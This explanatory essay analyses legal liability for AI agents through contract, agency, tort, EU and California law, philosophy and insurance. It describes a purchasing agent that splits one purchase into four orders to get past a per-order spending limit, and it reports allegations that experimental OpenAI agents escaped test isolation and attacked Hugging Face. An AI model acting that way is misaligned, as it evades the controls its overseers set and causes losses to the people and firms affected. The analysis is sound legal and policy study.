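If a manager would have negotiated a 10 per cent discount on the laptops, the company has lost 1,800 euros. Who bears that loss depends mainly on the company's contract with the provider.

Under ordinary software terms, the provider promises that the agent will be available and will apply the limits the customer enters, and the customer accepts every order placed with its credentials. Under a managed purchasing contract, the provider promises that the agent will never commit more than 5,000 euros to one need without a manager's recorded approval. The provider checks for that approval itself and compensates the customer for any breach.

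| | Software terms | Managed purchasing |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The agent's plan, and a rule that checked each order separately | The same |
| Answerable | The head of procurement, who approved the rule | The provider, for the missing check |
| Pays the 1,800 euros | The company | The provider |

Small changes in the facts can alter these results. If an employee had told the managed service that the laptops were for four unrelated projects, the provider would have a good argument for paying less or nothing. If the provider under software terms had known for months that its agents split orders and had said nothing, the company might argue that the provider should have warned it. The delegation contract that Beheshti and colleagues propose would name the person accountable inside the company, but it could not move the loss to a provider that never agreed to bear it.

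### Whether the orders bind the company

The supplier is not a party to either contract. It received four valid orders and wants 18,000 euros.

In law, an agent is a person who acts for another person, called the principal. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary from 2006, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so software cannot be an agent. The company has therefore placed the four orders itself, through a program. The result would probably be the same if a human buyer had split the purchase, because a principal is bound when its own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the buyer has authority, even if the buyer ignored private instructions.

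Legislators dealt with automated contracts well before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, lets electronic agents form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. A model law that the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted in 2024 attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. It also offers countries an optional exception for actions that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known this. The exception would not cover four ordinary orders for laptops, because the supplier would have no reason to suspect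 anything.

Older case law on mistakes fits language models less well. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a Singapore trading platform led programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority of the Court of Appeal considered what that side's programmer knew when writing the program, because a deterministic program does only what it was programmed to do. Nobody programmed the purchasing agent to place four orders, so a court would have to consider something else, perhaps what the company knew when it deployed the agent.

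### A chatbot's wrong answer

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for what its software tells people. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It told him that he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

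The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care as its customer and had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, when the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

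The ruling is weaker authority than its fame implies. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other legal academics, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis of the problem. Air Canada gave no evidence of how the chatbot worked, and it relied on contract terms without producing them. A company that did produce its terms might fare better. Moffatt complained about wrong information, so the tribunal did not have to consider software that spends a customer's money.

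### European rules on defective products and AI

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable, so an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A court must consider the effects of any ability a product has to keep learning after release when judging whether it is defective. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared after release if the defect came from software, or a missing safety update, within the manufacturer's control.

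Several of its provisions suit a chain of AI suppliers. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product, and each is then liable for the full damage. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely. Contracts cannot exclude this liability.

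None of this helps the business that paid too much for laptops, because only natural persons can claim. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. A person whose household agent deleted the family photographs might have a claim.

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue under national fault-based rules, including some with claims that the Product Liability Directive does not cover. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Claims outside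 the Product Liability Directive still depend on contracts and each country's law.

The EU AI Act mostly creates duties towards regulators, and it gives an injured customer no right to damages. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and give the firms that build on them enough information to understand the models' abilities and limits. Providers whose models pose systemic risks must also assess and reduce them and report serious incidents. Organisations that use high-risk systems must keep logs and assign competent people to oversee the systems. Buying office equipment is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the purchasing company has few of these duties. A breach of the Act may still help a claimant to show carelessness or a defect under other laws.

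### The defence that the AI acted alone

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from asserting as a defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The provision came from bill AB 316 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which describes it as narrow but targeted.

*AB 316* (2025), an early legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that developers and users may be unable to foresee what an autonomous system does, so courts may struggle to apply rules that depend on foreseeable harm and blameworthy conduct.

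The statute doesn't remove that difficulty, because defendants can still offer evidence on causation and foreseeability, and the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) confirms that they can also point to the fault of others. A provider could not defend itself by saying that the agent decided to split the order, but it could argue that nobody could reasonably have expected an agent to do so, or that the customer's rule was to blame. The foreseeability argument gets weaker as evidence about agents accumulates, since a provider whose own tests had shown splitting could hardly call it unforeseeable.

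### California's suit and the Commission's plans

Foreseeability is also central to the largest pending case. On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. No court has ruled on the claims.

OpenAI has admitted some of the facts. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the company acknowledged in August that experimental models had bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet and had compromised some of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

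The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, deliberately left out safeguards, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

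In its complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and refers to it as OpenAI's own. It argues that an attack of this general kind was a predictable result of decisions people made beforehand. It doesn't claim that anyone could have predicted which agents would recruit which others, or which weakness they would find. If courts accept this argument, the unpredictability of an agent's individual steps will protect its developer much less.

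California's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights a community shares. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, restitution and the surrender of profits. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

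Unnamed people told Bloomberg that the European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission has only requested information and is assessing the replies. If it found breaches of the AI Act, it could fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

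Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but an evaluation meant to stay in an isolated environment is hard to classify as real-world testing. Stanciuc's report mentions that the incidents could instead be treated as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

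### Whether anyone is responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". On the usual view, we can fairly hold people responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee and control it. A machine that changes its own rules as it operates may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or prevent. It would then be unfair to blame either of them and pointless to blame the machine. Matthias concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

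Many language-model agents don't learn in this way, because their underlying model stays fixed while they work. But the argument depends only on a lack of foresight and control, which can also arise when an agent chooses its own steps.

Peter Königs replied in 2022 that it is unclear whether such gaps exist and, if they do, why they would be a serious problem. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) groups him with the "deflationists", who think existing institutions can handle the uncertainty. The law already makes people pay for harm they did not foresee in detail. Employers pay for their employees' mistakes, and manufacturers pay for defects that no reasonable inspection would have found. A company that gives an agent the power to spend money, knowing that the agent is unpredictable, can also fairly be held responsible for that decision.

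The two sides are partly talking about different things. In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the responsibility gap into culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which is the duty to prevent future harm. Liability rules and insurance can ensure that someone compensates the victim, and named owners and good records can provide an explanation. None of these makes anyone culpable if everyone acted reasonably, and John Danaher has argued that people who want someone to punish may find nobody who deserves it. This hardly matters when the loss is a discount worth 1,800 euros, but it matters much more when an agent's decision contributes to a death.

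### The Accountability Horizon

In April 2026 Tibebu and Shemtaga tried to turn this dispute into mathematics. They represent people and AI agents as points in a network, with an arrow wherever one participant's output influences another. A scheme of responsibility gives each participant a share of every type of outcome, and they call it legitimate if it satisfies four axioms:

- **Attributability:** anyone with a share must have had a causal effect on the outcome.
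- **Foreseeability Bound:** nobody's share may exceed the probability of the outcome given what they did and knew.
- **Non-Vacuity:** at least one share must reach some minimum size.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem concerns feedback loops that contain at least one person and one AI agent. A manager and an agent form such a loop if the manager's comments change the agent's next proposal and that proposal prompts new comments. They don't form one if the manager only accepts or rejects finished proposals and the agent never adapts.

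Each agent's autonomy is the product of two fractions. One is the share of its actions outside what its supervisor would approve. The other is the share of the information in its beliefs that the supervisor lacks. Let Λ be the lowest such product among the AI agents in these loops, and n the number of participants in the smallest loop. No legitimate scheme exists if:

Λ > 1 − 1/n

The proof starts from an outcome that only the participants in the loop can affect. By Attributability, nobody else can have a share. By a lemma, no participant can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, because every prediction depends on the partly hidden decisions of an agent. The Foreseeability Bound caps each share at that figure, so the shares total at most n(1 − Λ). Above the threshold this total is less than 1, which contradicts Completeness. The proof does not use Non-Vacuity.

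Suppose the example purchasing agent and a manager form a loop of two, so the threshold is 0.5. If the agent's two fractions are 0.8 and 0.7, Λ is 0.56. Each participant can then bear at most 44 per cent of the responsibility, and 12 per cent belongs to nobody. Much of the remaining 88 per cent may belong to the software, since the scheme lets an AI agent hold a share even though it can't pay damages.

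### Testing the theorem's assumptions

The final addition is correct, but the earlier steps are unsound. The lemma wrongly equates how good a prediction is with how much a supervisor's information improves it. If tests show that an agent splits nine in ten large purchases, its manager can be 90 per cent confident that it will split the next one, even without any of the information the agent has. If the agent is fully autonomous, the lemma puts that confidence at zero.

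The Foreseeability Bound also causes problems when no AI is involved. If someone leaves a candle burning, with a 5 per cent chance of starting a fire, and the house burns down, the bound limits that person's responsibility to 5 per cent. Completeness requires the shares of responsibility to total 100 per cent, but nobody else was involved. No legitimate scheme therefore exists under these axioms, although the paper claims that one always does when there is no feedback loop. Its proof that legitimate schemes exist below the threshold assumes that the participants' probabilities add up to at least 1, which is false for any sufficiently unlikely accident. Courts avoid the problem by asking whether harm of that kind was a foreseeable risk. If it was, the careless person is normally liable for all the harm.

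Attributability also excludes too much. Because the model holds fixed the decisions of everyone outside the loop, it assigns no causal effect to the executive who bought the agent or the provider that wrote its instructions. But they chose to create the loop, and an investigator would question them first.

The threshold also rises with the size of the loop, from 0.5 for two participants to 0.9 for ten. This has the doubtful implication that adding eight reviewers to a purchase makes it easier to assign responsibility, because there are more people to take a share. When ten people sign a document, it can be hard to find out which of them read it.

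Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the result on 3,000 randomly generated networks and found no exceptions. But their program calculated the unassigned share with the theorem's own formula, so the test could only show that the program matched the mathematics. They say the experiments check the model's internal consistency, not its fit to real systems. The worked examples also use invented values, with a hospital scoring 0.175 and a trading firm 0.621, both below the threshold of 0.667 for loops of three.

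Even a repaired theorem would apply only to schemes that divide responsibility among individuals. Under joint and several liability, a court can hold each defendant liable for all of an indivisible harm and leave them to settle the shares among themselves. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this doctrine as a precedent for sharing responsibility, and suggest assigning some responsibility to groups. They also accept that the impossibility no longer holds if a scheme requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome. Company law has long taken a similar approach, treating a company as one legal person that is responsible for its staff and equipment.

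### What each liability rule encourages

A rule that finds someone to pay may still fail to prevent the next loss. Suppose, in a constructed example, that a check on total spending would cost the purchasing provider 30,000 euros a year. Without it, customers lose an expected 50,000 euros a year to split orders, and with it they lose 5,000. The check is worth having, since it lowers the total cost from 50,000 to 35,000 euros. Whether the provider installs it depends on how much of the loss it bears:

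| Liability rule | Provider's cost without the check | Provider's cost with the check | Installs it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30,000 | No |
| Strict liability | 50,000 | 35,000 | Yes |
| Fault, if customers can always prove it | 50,000 | 30,000 | Yes |
| Fault, if they can prove it for 40% of losses | 20,000 | 30,000 | No |
| Provider always pays half | 25,000 | 32,500 | No |

Strict liability makes the provider pay for harm whether or not it was careless. The provider therefore has a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to demand, and to include the remaining risk in its price. But the customer has less reason to write a good spending rule, unless its own carelessness reduces what it can recover.

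A fault-based rule gives both providers and customers a reason to be careful, because customers bear the losses that remain once the provider has taken reasonable care. But it works only if customers can prove the provider was careless. Proof may be hard to get when the provider holds the traces, test results and release manifests, which is why disclosure and presumptions matter so much in European law. Plaintiffs may also plead both negligence and strict liability. Florida did so in a June 2026 suit over ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), though its claims are only allegations.

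A fixed split of liability can leave every party with too little at stake to act. Joint and several liability protects the customer better, because the customer can recover the whole loss from any one solvent defendant. It also gives the agent provider a reason to vet its model and tool suppliers. But if the defendants have agreed in advance to split every loss equally, the last row of the table again describes the provider's position.

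When an agent breaks a precise rule, such as a spending limit, it is usually better to put the whole loss on whoever can run the check most cheaply, which in the managed contract is the provider. Fault-based liability suits questions of judgement, such as whether a laptop was good value, because a provider that had to guarantee the result would probably refer every purchase to a person.

### Contract terms and insurance

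Companies can decide much of this allocation themselves by contract. The contract should specify who runs each check and who pays for an investigation, give the customer access to the traces, and require prompt notice of incidents and model changes. It also needs an indemnity, in which one side promises to cover the other's losses from claims by outsiders such as suppliers.

Caps on liability matter as much as the promises. If a cap reduced the provider's expected payments in the example to 24,000 euros, the provider would save money by leaving out the check. Liability terms must also match along the chain of contracts. If a change to the model leads the agent to split one purchase for each of the provider's 60 customers, and each customer loses 1,800 euros, the provider owes them 108,000 euros in total. If its contract with the model provider caps claims at 10,000 euros, it must bear at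 least 98,000 euros itself.

An insurer can take over part of that risk. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover for AI systems that perform below an agreed standard. Other insurers are limiting their cover for AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for January 2026 that exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies. A company should therefore check whether its existing policy covers an agent's actions, and whether it covers purely financial losses at all.

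Insurers have reason to be cautious, because agents that share a model can fail together. If 1,000 customers each have a 1 per cent chance of losing 100,000 euros in a year, the expected total loss is 1 million euros. If the losses are independent, an insurer will usually receive between four and 16 claims a year. If the only danger is a faulty model update that affects everyone, it will receive no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims totalling 100 million euros in the other. The expected loss is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive the year when every customer claims.

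Insurance can also weaken the incentive to prevent losses, because the insurer pays for them. Insurers counter this with deductibles, which leave the first part of each loss with the policyholder, and with lower premiums for safer practices. For an agent service, an insurer could ask for the behaviour contract, the results of repeated tests and proof that the harness blocks unapproved orders. The provider in the example might then install its 30,000-euro check to get a lower premium, even if no customer ever sued.
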